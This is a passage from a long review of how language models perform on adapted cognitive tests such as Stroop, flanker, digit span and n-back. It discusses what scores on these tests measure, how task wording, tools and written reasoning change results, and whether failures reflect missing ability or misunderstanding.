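On incongruent items, models answered with the irrelevant word 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people. As in Patel's experiment, these answers made up most of the models' errors, here about five-sixths. Models in the text version read the colour from a label and didn't have to see it, so problems with images can't be the only source of Stroop errors in language models.

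The excess was much smaller in the nine largest models, those with at least 27 billion parameters. Their interference was 4.3 points greater than people's, with an interval from 3.1 points less to 14.2 points more. Only three of the nine showed more interference than the human average. These models are also transformers, so the architecture evidently does not make a large Stroop effect inevitable, at least with this text version of the test.

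These results don't establish that scale removes the effect. The results from nine models in six families are compatible with an excess of 14 points, and Hou and colleagues found no reliable trend between interference and size across the whole set. Larger models may also differ from smaller ones in their training. People mostly show interference by slowing down, so a model with a human-sized drop in accuracy doesn't necessarily handle conflict as they do.

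### Flanker and go/no-go results

The average flanker result hides a larger effect in some of the models. Conflict from the neighbouring symbols raised error rates by 12.5 percentage points in models and 5.9 in people, a difference that wasn't reliable. But only 18 of the 54 models did better than chance on congruent items. In those 18, interference exceeded the human figure by 31.9 points, with an interval from 17.6 to 46.7.

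The figures imply that the other 36 models averaged almost no interference, but this doesn't show good control. A model that guesses between LEFT and RIGHT will be right about half the time whatever the neighbours are, so conflict can't lower its accuracy. A small interference effect is evidence of good control only in a model that can do the easy items.

Selecting models by their congruent scores could exaggerate the effect, because some models will have passed by luck, and their lucky scores widen the gap. Hou and colleagues checked this by selecting models on one set of items and measuring the effect on another. An excess of 34 to 35 points remained. De Langis and colleagues also found that accuracy fell on their letter version, from near perfect to between about 40% and 60%.

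On the go/no-go task, models responded to 25.4% of the no-go items and people to 21.4%, which is not a reliable difference. The nine largest models responded to none of them. People have only a moment to hold back a habitual press, but in the text version the model reads a colour word and answers PRESS or WITHHOLD, with no deadline and no movement to cancel. A perfect score may therefore show only that the model can apply a simple rule, not that it has better inhibition than people.

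The same reasoning applies, less strongly, to the Stroop and flanker results. Hou and colleagues did not test people on the text versions, so the gap between models and people includes any effect of changing the task. The difference between congruent and incongruent items within each model is stronger evidence.

### Words and colours in images

Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, returned to images, but with one word in each. They printed ten colour words in each of ten colours, which gave 10 congruent and 90 incongruent images, and tested eight models that process both images and text.

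Two of the eight, CLIP and SigLIP-2, match images to captions instead of writing answers. They convert an image and a caption into lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measure how closely the two point in the same direction. Teker and colleagues offered ten captions, such as "The text is written in red color", and counted the best match as the model's answer. CLIP matched all 10 congruent images to the right colour but only 18 of the 90 incongruent ones. With captions about the word instead of the colour, it got 88 of the 90 right. SigLIP-2 had a larger gap, with 5.6% for colour and 100% for the word. On a larger set of more than 23,000 images with varied backgrounds and tones, CLIP's accuracy was 15.9% for colour and 99.5% for the word.

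CLIP could detect the colours. As Teker and colleagues reduced the contrast between the letters and the background, the rate at which CLIP chose the right colour rose from 12% to 32%, and it reached 100% when the letters blended completely into the background. Scrambling the letters of the word also raised the rate, to 78%.

These results closely resemble the Stroop effect, even though CLIP has no goal to maintain and can't be instructed to ignore the word. It selects the caption that best fits the image, and the printed word has the most influence on the fit. A large drop on incongruent items can therefore come entirely from the strength of the competing feature. In a model that does take instructions, the same drop could come from a strong competing feature, weak control or both, and the score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

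Another check suggests that the competition in CLIP differs from the kind that psychologists describe. Teker and colleagues printed the nonsense word "zarp" in each colour and added "zarp" to the list of possible colours. CLIP chose "zarp" every time. It was matching the letters in the image to the same letters in a caption, whether or not they meant anything. A person asked for the print colour would be unlikely to answer "zarp". This result also suggests that the models might have scored almost perfectly on Patel's X strings because a string of Xs is not a plausible answer to a question about colour. Patel gave Dolan a different explanation, that automatic reading requires meaningful words.

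### How the wording changes the result

The other six models in the experiment write free text. For most of them, the question was "What color is the word in this image?" Teker and colleagues chose this ambiguous wording on purpose. BLUE printed in red could count as a blue word or a red one. On the incongruent images, Kosmos-2 never gave the print colour, InstructBLIP gave it 28.9% of the time, and LLaVA gave it 54.4% of the time. BLIP-2 mentioned both the word and the colour in 31.1% of its answers, a sensible response to an unclear question.

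The models' general preference for the word has only a limited resemblance to human behaviour, though Teker and colleagues describe it as "similar to humans". In the human data that Hou and colleagues used, people answered with the word on about 4% of incongruent items.

The accuracy of the sixth model, Qwen2-VL, depended heavily on the instructions. It got 31.1% of incongruent images right when told to ignore the written word and answer only with the ink colour, but 60.0% when given a shorter instruction that asked for the ink colour and didn't mention ignoring anything. Teker and colleagues suggest that mentioning the word may draw the model's attention to it.

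They then tried nine wordings, and accuracy ranged from 24% to 97%. They explain this by saying that specific, unambiguous wording works best, but that doesn't fit all of the scores. "What is the color of the letters in this picture?" got 97%, while "State the ink color of the letters" got 37%, although it is at least as specific. The idea about naming the word doesn't explain the lowest score either, which came from a request for "ink color only". Nobody could have predicted this ranking from the instructions, so a wording that seems clear to a person doesn't guarantee a fair test.

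With the best wording, Qwen2-VL could name the colour of a single conflicting word 97% of the time, even though it has only about 7 billion parameters and dates from 2024, which makes it small and old by current standards. A researcher who had used only the worst wording would have concluded that it lacked this ability. However, its accuracy depends so much on phrasing that it can't be trusted to ignore the word in general.

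Teker and colleagues attribute Qwen2-VL's better performance to its size and its training to follow instructions. The comparison can't establish that, because InstructBLIP and LLaVA are about as large as Qwen2-VL, and Qwen2-VL received clearer questions.

### Evidence from inside CLIP

Teker and colleagues also looked in CLIP's embeddings for the source of the word's advantage. They compared images of plain colours, grey words and coloured words. Adding words to the colours made the embeddings differ from one another much more than adding colours to the words did.

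They next estimated a direction in that space for each word and each colour by averaging the embeddings of images that shared the feature and keeping the dimensions that varied least. The word directions were about twice as long as the colour directions, with mean lengths of 6.36 and 2.99. The colour directions were also nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of 0.79 (1 means identical). If the directions for red and blue almost coincide, moving along either one hardly distinguishes the two colours.

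Teker and colleagues tested whether these directions affect CLIP's choices by editing image embeddings. To turn the word RED into BLUE, they subtracted the direction for the word RED from an image's embedding and added the one for BLUE. An edit succeeded if the new embedding fitted the new caption better than the old one. Editing the word succeeded for every pair, but editing the colour succeeded for only 36.7% of pairs and produced almost no change in fit on average.

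The greater length of the word directions can't be the whole explanation. Even when Teker and colleagues doubled the size of the edits, which would make a typical colour edit about as large as an ordinary word edit, changing the colour worked no better than chance. They acknowledge that their method may underestimate colour if CLIP spreads the information too widely for an average to capture.

This evidence is closer to what Borsboom and colleagues' definition of validity requires. But the edits change only the representation of the word or the colour, so they help explain why the wrong response is strong without identifying a process that suppresses it.

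It is also uncertain how far the finding extends beyond CLIP, the only model in which Teker and colleagues made these edits. LLaVA receives its images through a larger version of CLIP and still named the print colour in more than half of the incongruent images, so enough colour information must reach the language part of the system for it to use. CLIP itself doesn't always favour the word over the colour. When Teker and colleagues generated more realistic pictures, it favoured the word on a red EXIT sign but the colour on a green STOP sign.

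### Why one figure won't do

The table shows how widely Stroop results vary. For the word lists, Patel and colleagues in their abstract describe accuracy in the congruent condition as "excellent", without giving a figure.

| Test-taker | Task | Congruent | Incongruent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Coloured words | 97.6% | 92.5% | Hou and colleagues |
| 54 open-weight models | Word and colour label as text | 92.6% | 55.5% | Hou and colleagues |
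| GPT-4o | Image of 5 words | Excellent | 91% | PNAS Nexus |
| GPT-4o | Image of 40 words | Excellent | 15% | PNAS Nexus |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Image of 40 words | Excellent | 24% | PNAS Nexus |
| CLIP | Image of one word, ten captions | 100% | 20% | Teker and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL | Image of one word, told to ignore the word | 100% | 31.1% | Teker and colleagues |
| Qwen2-VL | Image of one word, shorter question | 100% | 60% | Teker and colleagues |

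Conflict between a word and a colour consistently lowers accuracy in models of many families, in both text and images, and the models typically err by answering with the word. This is good evidence that irrelevant words can determine a model's answer.

How badly a model does depends on how the task is set up, and the clearest evidence comes from changing the task for a single model. Lengthening the list lowered GPT-4o's score by 76 percentage points, and rewording the question changed Qwen2-VL's by 73. Both changes are about twice as large as the 37-point gap between people and the average open-weight model on incongruent items. The nine largest models in *CogBattery* came close to the human result on a task where the average model did badly, but differences between models are harder to interpret because a larger model usually also has newer and better training.

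Some language models do fail tests of interference badly. But GPT-4o's score of 15% came from naming forty colours in one image, and there is no basis for treating it as the level of inhibition in GPT-4o, still less in transformers generally. The effect of wording was tested on single words and the effect of length on lists, so it is also unclear how much of the collapse on long lists a better instruction would prevent. If a better instruction helped GPT-4o as much as it helped Qwen2-VL, the case for a deep limit would be much weaker. If accuracy still collapsed under every reasonable wording but stayed high for the X strings, misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation and Patel's account a more likely one.

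## Is it still the same test after it has been adapted for a model?

Adapting the Stroop task for a language model affects what the score can measure. In a typical computer version for people, one coloured word appears on a screen, the participant presses a key as fast as they can, and the next word follows a fifth of a second later. The version in *The effects of binge drinking on attention in young adults* has 84 trials and scores interference in both reaction time and accuracy. A language model may instead be given the colour as a written label, or one image of forty words, with no deadline in either case.

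### Without a clock

The psychologist J. Ridley Stroop's original result was a difference in how long people took. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), they needed 110.3 seconds to name the ink colours of 100 colour words printed in mismatched inks, 74% longer than the 63.3 seconds they needed to name the colours of 100 plain squares. If time isn't measured, most of the human effect disappears, leaving a drop of about 5 percentage points in accuracy.

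A model that answers directly can't slow down for a hard item, because it produces each token with one pass through the network. De Langis and colleagues therefore recorded the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer instead of reaction time. On the flanker task, this probability was lower for incongruent items even when the model answered correctly, so it detects conflict that causes no errors. But the probability shows how close the model came to a different answer, whereas reaction time in people reflects the extra work of avoiding a wrong answer.

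The amount a reasoning model writes before answering is a closer counterpart to reaction time. People take longer to answer incongruent flanker items than congruent ones, but the reasoning models that de Langis and colleagues tested wrote about as much for both. The models seem to have applied the same long procedure to every item, whether or not there was any conflict to resolve.

Time pressure also keeps people from using slow strategies. Someone who responds to a flanker item within 300 to 500 milliseconds can't count the letters or reason through the instructions. A reasoning model, which may write thousands of tokens about one item, can do both.

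### What replaces the ink and the eyes

The Stroop conflict in people comes from having more practice at reading words than at naming colours. Children who can't yet read show little interference, and it grows as reading becomes automatic. The interference also runs mainly in one direction. In Stroop's experiment, the ink colours didn't slow people down when they read the words.

In the text version that Hou and colleagues used, the colour is a written label, so the irrelevant word may not be the more habitual answer. Researchers could check by reversing the instruction, so that the model reports the word and ignores the colour label. If errors rise just as much as they did under the original instruction, the task measures how well a model selects one of two labelled items rather than its ability to override a habit.

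The text version of the flanker task has a different problem. A person looks at the middle letter, while a model has to identify the middle token in the row. De Langis and colleagues confirmed that no two letters shared a token, so the model received them separately. Even so, one reasoning model's output raised the possibility that "the middle letter" meant the third in the sequence.

A model that miscounts and picks a letter next to the target will still be right on congruent items and wrong on incongruent ones, which is the same pattern of scores that distraction produces. Rows in which the neighbouring letters have no assigned response would help to distinguish the two, because a model that miscounts should also do badly on those.

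### Fifty digits

In the forward digit span task, participants repeat a series of digits in order. Adults manage about seven. De Langis and colleagues gave six open-weight models lists of 50 digits, and every model scored 99% or 100%. The researchers found no upper limit, and concluded from this and other tasks that language models have a larger working memory than people do.

The comparison doesn't support that conclusion. A person's digit span is the number of digits they can remember until they answer, after the digits are gone, but the models still had all 50 digits in their context. To write the 31st digit, a model only has to find its place in the list and copy the next one, and attention is well suited to looking up earlier tokens. A person could also copy 50 digits from a printed list, but that wouldn't measure their digit span.

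A span is also supposed to mark a limit, which psychologists find by lengthening the list until the person fails. The models didn't fail, so 50 is just the length that de Langis and colleagues chose. If a model did fail on a longer list, that would show a limit on how accurately it can copy or how much context it can handle, but not how much it can retain once the digits are gone.

Results for backward span, in which the participant repeats the digits in reverse, make the difference clearer. With 15 digits, accuracy ranged from 0% for the smaller Qwen2 model to 83% for the larger Llama 3.1. The digits were just as available as in the forward task, so loss of storage can't explain the errors. Hou and colleagues found a similar contrast across their 54 models:

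| Task | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| 9 digits forward | 75.0% | 32.7% |
| 3 digits backward | 61.1% | 96.1% |

No single memory capacity fits both rows, because a memory that can hold nine digits can also hold three. Hou and colleagues say these scores don't estimate capacity, because the list remains visible to the model.

They give the same warning about a word-learning test that presents the same 16 words five times, aloud to people and as text to models. People recalled 7.2 words after the first presentation and gained about 1.5 with each repetition. Models recalled 13.5 at first and then got slightly worse. A psychologist who saw that flat curve in a patient might suspect a learning disorder, but the models had the list in their context throughout, so they had little to learn.

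Making the tasks equivalent for people and models is difficult. Researchers could let people see the digits while they answer, but then the human test would no longer measure memory. They could delete the digits from the model's context, but a model that hadn't written them down elsewhere would have nothing to recall. A better option may be a task whose answer is nowhere in the text, such as tracking a running total through a long series of changes without writing it down. In earlier work of this kind, Hou and colleagues linked difficulty to the number of successive updates.

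De Langis and colleagues summarise their results as "strong memory, weak control", but the evidence for strong memory comes largely from tasks in which the models could look up information that people had to remember.

### Practice rounds and long lists

People usually practise before a test. Hou and colleagues gave models an n-back task without a practice round and didn't adjust the difficulty to their performance. A model's low score may therefore include mistakes that a person would have made only during practice.

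Long lists have a precedent in human testing. In *An Adaptable, Open-Access Test Battery to Study the Fractionation of Executive-Functions*, participants see 24 mismatched colour words on one screen and name the ink colours aloud. They are scored on how much worse they do than on a screen of colour patches. The forty-word images that Patel and colleagues gave to GPT-4o and Claude extend this format.

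Answering a whole Stroop list in one output creates a difficulty for models that people don't face in the same form. Once a model has read out a few words instead of naming their colours, its context contains examples of reading, and language models tend to continue patterns in their context. A few early mistakes could therefore make its accuracy collapse on the rest of the list.

Researchers could test this by showing the same forty words one at a time, each in a new conversation. If accuracy stayed high, the collapse would be due to the list format, perhaps because of earlier errors or a crowded image, and not to conflict alone. This version would still test inhibition but no longer goal maintenance, because the model would receive the instruction again with every word.

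### Does running code count?

TechRadar reports that GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode completed the Stroop lists without errors by writing and running code. Patel told Dolan that models don't always use code but tend to solve the task perfectly when they do.

Patel doesn't accept it as a pass when a model completes the Stroop task using a program that reads the colour values of the image. The task measures inhibition only if the word competes with the colour, and such a program never reads the word. People can also avoid the conflict, for example by blurring their vision, and Patel says that this invalidates the assessment. Even a perfect score obtained that way wouldn't measure their inhibition. He makes the same objection to written reasoning, and thinks that such shortcuts conceal a weakness that becomes critical as goals grow more complex. This is a serious concern, because many real distractions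 can't be removed by a short program.

The opposing view is that the reasoning and tools are part of the system being tested. People use inner speech to stay on task, and a participant who silently repeats "colour, not word" isn't cheating. De Langis and colleagues tested reasoning models because the written steps might act as a kind of central executive, the part of working memory that psychologists believe directs attention.

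Written reasoning raised accuracy on incongruent flanker items from 47% to 91% in a small Llama model and from 64% to 98.5% in a larger Qwen model. Hou and colleagues' n-back results also favored reasoning. Of the 32 models that did better than chance at 2-back, only three averaged at least 80% across matches and non-matches. All three were reasoning models with between 4 and 14 billion parameters, and they outperformed direct-answer models several times their size. On backward digit span, however, reasoning improved some weak models but brought none to perfect accuracy, and models sometimes repeated themselves without reaching an answer.

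One way to judge an aid is to ask which part of the task it takes over. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, gave GPT-4 letter puzzles such as "if a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become?", but with a shuffled alphabet. GPT-4 solved 21.7% of them. When it could run code, it did about as well as people. It used the code only to find each letter's position in the alphabet, and when the researchers told it not to run code, its score fell back to 22.5%. GPT-4 was bad at counting positions, an auxiliary demand of the task. The code did the counting, and the model still had to solve the analogy itself.

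Code that names the colours in a Stroop list does the opposite, because it takes over the part of the task that the test is meant to measure, so Patel is right to object to it. His objection is weaker for written reasoning about an image. A model that writes "name the ink, not the word" still has to get the colour from an image that contains the word, so the conflict remains. Writing the instruction out is closer to repeating it silently than to blurring one's vision. Reasoning about a text flanker item is harder to classify, because a model that numbers the letters and picks the middle one has turned a test of distraction into a counting task.

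### A parallel dispute about puzzles

The same disagreement arose over reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave these models puzzles that can be made harder step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the puzzle takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks (31 moves), but its accuracy collapsed at about eight (255 moves). Giving models the algorithm didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are fundamentally limited in carrying out exact procedures.

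Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the experiment had failed to separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out a long list of moves. Some models stopped listing moves and gave keeping the answer short as the reason. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the moves for 15 disks, several models did very well, although he ran only a few trials. He also pointed out that some versions of another puzzle, about crossing a river, had no solution.

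Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, added that small errors accumulate. A model that gets each move right 99.99% of the time has only a 44% chance of getting through the 8,191 moves needed for 13 disks without an error. They called the collapse an "agentic gap", by which they meant that the models could reason but lacked the means to act.

These objections don't fully explain the collapse. Lawsen estimates that the output limit would allow 12 or 13 disks, well above the number at which models failed. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came at around move 50, which looks more like a mistake than a decision to stop. A constant error rate per move doesn't explain the collapse either. If "nearly perfect" means 95% with five disks, the same rate would give 66% with eight, but the actual score was near zero. The unsolvable river puzzles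 had six or more pairs of travellers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing with three.

Both sides agree that models without tools can't reliably carry out long procedures, and that models with tools can often solve the same puzzles. They disagree about whether the failures are failures of reasoning. Listing every move is the more relevant version of the task for executive function, because the model has to keep its place and follow one rule through hundreds of steps. Writing a program to solve the puzzle mainly tests knowledge of the method.

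### Three different test-takers

Much of the dispute comes from using one name, such as GPT-5, for three different things. The first is a single pass through the network, which turns the context into the next token. The second is a reasoning model together with its written steps. The third is an agent, a model connected to software that runs code or other tools and returns the results.

An agent's success doesn't imply that the model could succeed alone. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), two reasoning models solved part of a many-step problem by running a program. The researchers then left the program and its output in the context but told the models that they could no longer run code. Accuracy was then at most 0.4%, even when the models could revise their answers.

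A single pass is hard to isolate. Even without written reasoning, a model that names forty colours makes at least one pass per colour and can read its earlier answers. In *Beyond Chains of Thought*, Hagendorff and Fabi (2025) used a stricter method based on the Stroop test. An item might tell the model to answer an unrelated question in Italian if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English otherwise. The prompt is in English, and the right answer is always in another language, so the model has to solve the problem and override its habit of replying in English before it writes its first word. They excluded reasoning models, which could have worked out the language before answering.

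The 18 models scored from 11.5% (Llama 4 Scout) to about 75% (GPT-4.5). When the researchers reversed the items so that English was correct, the average was 86.5%. They took this as evidence that the models were solving the problems, but a model that always replied in English would have scored 100% on the reversed items. High scores on both versions would be better evidence. A low score on the original items is also ambiguous, because a model can get the problem wrong or fail to switch languages.

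The table shows what a conflict task can support for each kind of test-taker, assuming that the model has understood the instructions.

| Test-taker | How to give the test | A good score supports | A poor score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass | The first token decides the answer | The network can resolve this conflict internally | It needs written steps or other help with this conflict |
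| Reasoning model | Written steps allowed, no tools | The model can keep to the instruction with the help of its own notes | Its notes aren't enough to keep it on task |
| Agent | Code and other tools allowed | The whole system can reach this goal | The system misses the goal despite its tools |

Khan and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without tools. Separating written reasoning from direct answers also matters, because the flanker scores differed so much between the two.

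Patel claims that transformer attention is limited. This is a claim about the network, so he can fairly exclude code from the test, and GPT-5's perfect score doesn't refute him. But he also told Dolan that executive control is essential for following instructions through long and complex interactions. Models often do such work as agents with tools, and a test that forbids tools can't measure how well they do it.

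Tests for agents need tasks that still require control when the agent has tools. Khan and colleagues give the example of a river-crossing puzzle with 20 pairs of travellers, which has too many possibilities for a program to try them all. GPT-4o wrote a program based on a faulty plan and presented the result as a solution. The reasoning model o4-mini also began with a faulty plan, but it ran a simulation, found the error and switched to a method that worked. These were single conversations, so they are weak evidence of how the two models compare in general. However, they show that an agent can fail to check its work or to abandon a bad plan even when it can write and run code.

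## When a model fails, does it lack the ability or misunderstand the task?

The n-back test has become the main example of this problem in language models. Gong and colleagues took GPT-3.5's decline from 1-back to 3-back as evidence of a limit of about three items. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, gave the same letter sequences to GPT-3.5 and seven other models and found that some of the models scored low because they were comparing each letter with the wrong earlier letter.

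Gong and colleagues tried to help GPT-3.5 by telling it after each answer whether it was right, or by asking it to think step by step. Its performance still fell from 1-back to 3-back. But their step-by-step prompt told the model to answer first and give its reasoning afterwards, so the reasoning could not improve that answer.

### Which task is the model doing?

In the sequence r, m, r, r, t, the 1-back and 2-back tasks call for different answers:

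| Letter shown | r | m | r | r | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter two back | none | none | r | m | r |
| Correct 2-back answer | no match | no match | match | no match | no match |
| Letter one back | none | r | m | r | r |
| Correct 1-back answer | no match | no match | no match | match | no match |

A model that does 1-back when told to do 2-back misses real matches and reports false ones, but its accuracy can still look fairly good. Only a third of the letters in Gong's sequences are matches, so a model that rarely answers "match" is right about two-thirds of the time.

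Hu and Lewis therefore made the models name the letter they were comparing, in answers such as "r and m are different". Before each test, they also showed the model a complete worked sequence. All eight models named the right letter every time at 1-back, but they differed widely at 2-back and 3-back:

| Models | Right letter at 2-back | Right letter at 3-back |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | 9–15% | 8–22% |
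| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 43% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 57% | 36% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 93% |

The weakest model, Qwen 1.5 14B, named the previous letter almost every time, from the start of the sequence to the end. Hu and Lewis also measured the probability each model gave to a full set of answers that fitted 1-back, 2-back or 3-back. Under 2-back instructions, Qwen 1.5 14B gave the 1-back answers the highest probability, even after the worked sequence. Gemma 2 27B did the same when it had only the instructions, but gave the 2-back answers the highest probability after the worked sequence. Llama 3.1 70B gave the 2-back answers the highest probability with the instructions alone.

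Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, found much the same in a spatial version of the *n*-back task, in which an X moves around a grid and the model reports whether it is in the same position as *n* steps earlier. They measured how strongly the model favoured "match" over "non-match" at each step, and compared this preference with repeats one, two and three steps back. It tracked repeats one step back most closely, even when the instructions asked for 2-back or 3-back. Liang and colleagues describe this as drift, but they averaged over whole sequences, so their results can't show whether the model ever started on the right task.

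To check whether the models could read the grids, they also asked for the row and column of the X. Accuracy was 77% to 82% for images and 54% to 81% for grids drawn in text, although the models did better at n-back with text. Naming a row and column requires counting, which n-back doesn't, so the check may have underestimated how well the models could read the grids.

### Starting correctly and drifting

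Gemma 2 27B started 2-back sequences correctly, but about halfway through, its answers began to fit 1-back more often than 2-back. Hu and Lewis put GPT-3.5 in the same group, but of the two, they present step-by-step results only for Gemma.

To find out whether Gemma's own mistakes caused the drift, the researchers wrote the first part of its answers themselves. The more 1-back answers they put in the context, the more Gemma continued with 1-back. Correct answers did not keep it on 2-back to the same degree, so Gemma was not just continuing whatever pattern it saw. It seems to return easily to 1-back as a default.

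An average over such a sequence combines early letters, when the model is mostly doing the right task, with later ones, when it mostly isn't, so it can't show how many letters the model can keep track of. Drift is a nuisance in a test of memory, but it may be part of what a test of executive function should detect, since keeping to the instruction is one of the abilities being tested.

### Ten letters back

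Llama 3.1 70B did well enough for Hu and Lewis to extend the test to 10-back, where it gave the right answer ("identical" or "different") for 71.92% of letters. That is only about five points above the 67% it would have scored by always answering "different". When they first gave the model worked examples for every level from 1-back to 10-back, its accuracy rose to 84.75%.

The model answered correctly 57% of the time without the graded examples and 72% with them. These averages appear to include the first ten letters of each sequence, for which the correct answer is "none". If the model got all of those right, it named the right letter for about a quarter of the rest without the graded examples and about half with them, compared with 5% for random guessing among 20 letters.

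So not all language models have a limit of three items. Even this model gets worse as *n* grows, but misunderstanding is an unlikely explanation. For every task from 1-back to 9-back, it gave the highest probability to the answers for the task it had been told to do, and the probability fell off evenly for tasks with a smaller or larger *n*.

Hu and Lewis also tried a practice round like those given to people, with four-letter sequences and a correction after each mistake. Qwen 1.5 14B never got two sequences in a row right. In sequences such as t, z, t, h, it compared each letter with the one before. But in sequences such as v, n, c, n, it correctly reported that the last letter matched, perhaps by copying a worked example with the same pattern. The same practice lowered Llama 3.1 70B's 3-back score from 93% to 62%, so a procedure that makes a test fairer for people can make it less fair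 for a model.

### Does doing 1-back prove misunderstanding?

Hu and Lewis argue that if a person made such systematic errors, we would conclude that they had misunderstood the task. But a model that understood 2-back and couldn't find the right letter might use the most recent one instead, and its errors would look the same.

In one of their experiments, they asked the models to write out the letters one back and two back before making the comparison, and even the weakest models improved greatly. Those models could evidently produce the right letter when the answer format spelled out the steps. However, the format also gives the model a running list. The letter it labelled "1 back" in its last answer is now two back, so the model only has to copy it. The models may therefore have improved because the format made the task clearer or because it made the task easier.

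### Errors that remain when the task is clear

Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, returned to the question with a design that prevents drift. The 15 models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters, first saw three solved sequences. During the test, the context showed the correct answer to every earlier letter, so a model could not build on its own mistakes. The *k*-back rule that best fitted a model's answers differed from the instructed one in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at 4-back or beyond. Median *d′* still fell from 2.57 at 1-back to 0.91 at 4-back, so performance can decline without drift or a switch to 1-back.

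Most errors were on lures, letters that repeat an earlier one at the wrong distance. At 2-back, the models typically answered "match" to 79% of lures that were one step off and to 4% of other non-matches. People also make more errors on lures.

Gong then looked inside the models. When a model missed a true match, the parts of its attention that mattered most for the task still focused on the right letter at least 84% of the time. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity told matches from lures almost perfectly, though the model's own answers barely distinguished them. Making attention more selective raised *d′* by only about 0.05, while removing half of the information that identified the other letters raised it by 0.60. In the largest model, this removal raised *d′* on the 3-back task from 1.60 to 3.38.

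Gong concludes that the models find the right letter but other letters interfere with the decision. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026) had already found evidence of such interference in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*. The architecture doesn't make this interference unavoidable, because two-layer transformers that Gong trained only on n-back showed no decline, provided they had a suitable way of encoding position.

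Gong compared only *k*-back rules, so a model could still be misunderstanding the task in a subtler way, by answering "Has this letter appeared recently?" Such a model would also accept most lures. It would improve when the other letters became harder to recognise, because the true match would be the only clear repeat left. It should accept recent repeats at any distance about equally often, which researchers could check by reporting false alarms separately for each distance.

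The n-back results from the 54 models in *CogBattery* need another explanation. Hou and colleagues found that at 2-back, both models and people answered "match" more often to lures than to ordinary non-targets. But models answered "match" to 32.8% of the ordinary non-targets, compared with 7.1% for people. This gap remained when the researchers left out 16 models that gave nearly the same answer every time, and it was no smaller for the nine largest models. Models also answered "match" only 5 percentage points more often to true matches than to lures, compared with 37 points for people.

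Doing 1-back by mistake wouldn't produce so many false alarms, because an ordinary non-target rarely repeats the letter before it. More likely, the models answered "match" too readily. Gong's much lower rate of 4% came from an experiment with solved examples and a decision threshold adjusted to each model. *CogBattery* used no practice round and took the models' answers without adjustment. The two studies also tested different models, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the procedure.

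### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in 1965. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues that it should also apply to machines.

Firestone gives two examples. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists instead measured how long babies looked at objects, the babies stared longer at ones that floated without support, which suggests that they did expect things to fall. Chimpanzees don't learn to speak, but they also lack the vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some signs but never the grammar. When researchers removed the suspected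 obstacle, the babies succeeded but the chimpanzee still failed, so this approach can confirm a lack of ability as well as rule one out.

Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, measured how much the demands of a test's format affect the performance of 13 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For example, they tested grammar by asking the model which of two sentences was better English, and also by checking which one it made more probable, which doesn't require it to interpret a question. Models generally did better when the demands were lower, and the difference tended to be greater in smaller models. A demanding format can therefore make a small model seem further behind a large one than it is.

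A less demanding test can also overstate a model's ability. Some of Hu and Frank's items were puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, and the easier version checked only whether the model gave the right answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Small models did so by a slight margin, but they gave other, unusual answers a higher probability than either, so they could pass this version without being able to solve the puzzle.

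Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers use the distinction between ability and performance to discount models' successes but rarely to question their failures. They describe a study in which people did better than models at sentences with several nested clauses. The people had received training and feedback, while the models had received no examples. When another researcher gave models a few examples, the models did at least as well as the people.

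Their second criticism is that evaluators credit a model with competence only if it succeeds the way humans do. They argue that a model with a general method of addition can add, even if its method differs from ours. By the same reasoning, a model that does n-back by looking up letters in its context can do n-back. But Gong and colleagues claimed that GPT-3.5 has a memory limit like ours, and whether that is true depends on how the model does the task.

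Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet the standard "under ideal conditions", which leaves open how much help is acceptable. Worked examples only clarify the task, but a running list of recent letters does part of it for the model.

### Did the model answer at all?

A model can also fail by refusing or by answering in the wrong format. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, separated such failures from sorting errors on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words under paired headings. Congruent pairs fit a stereotype, such as Male with Career and Female with Family, and incongruent pairs reverse it.

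Cohen and Kincaid first estimated how often a model gave a clear "A" or "B", then compared accuracy on congruent and incongruent items among only those valid answers. Suppose a model gives valid answers to 95% of congruent items and 85% of incongruent ones, and 90% of its valid answers are correct in both conditions. If the other responses count as errors, its accuracy is 85.5% on congruent items and 76.5% on incongruent ones. The 9-point difference looks like an interference effect, but it comes entirely from how often the model gave a valid answer.

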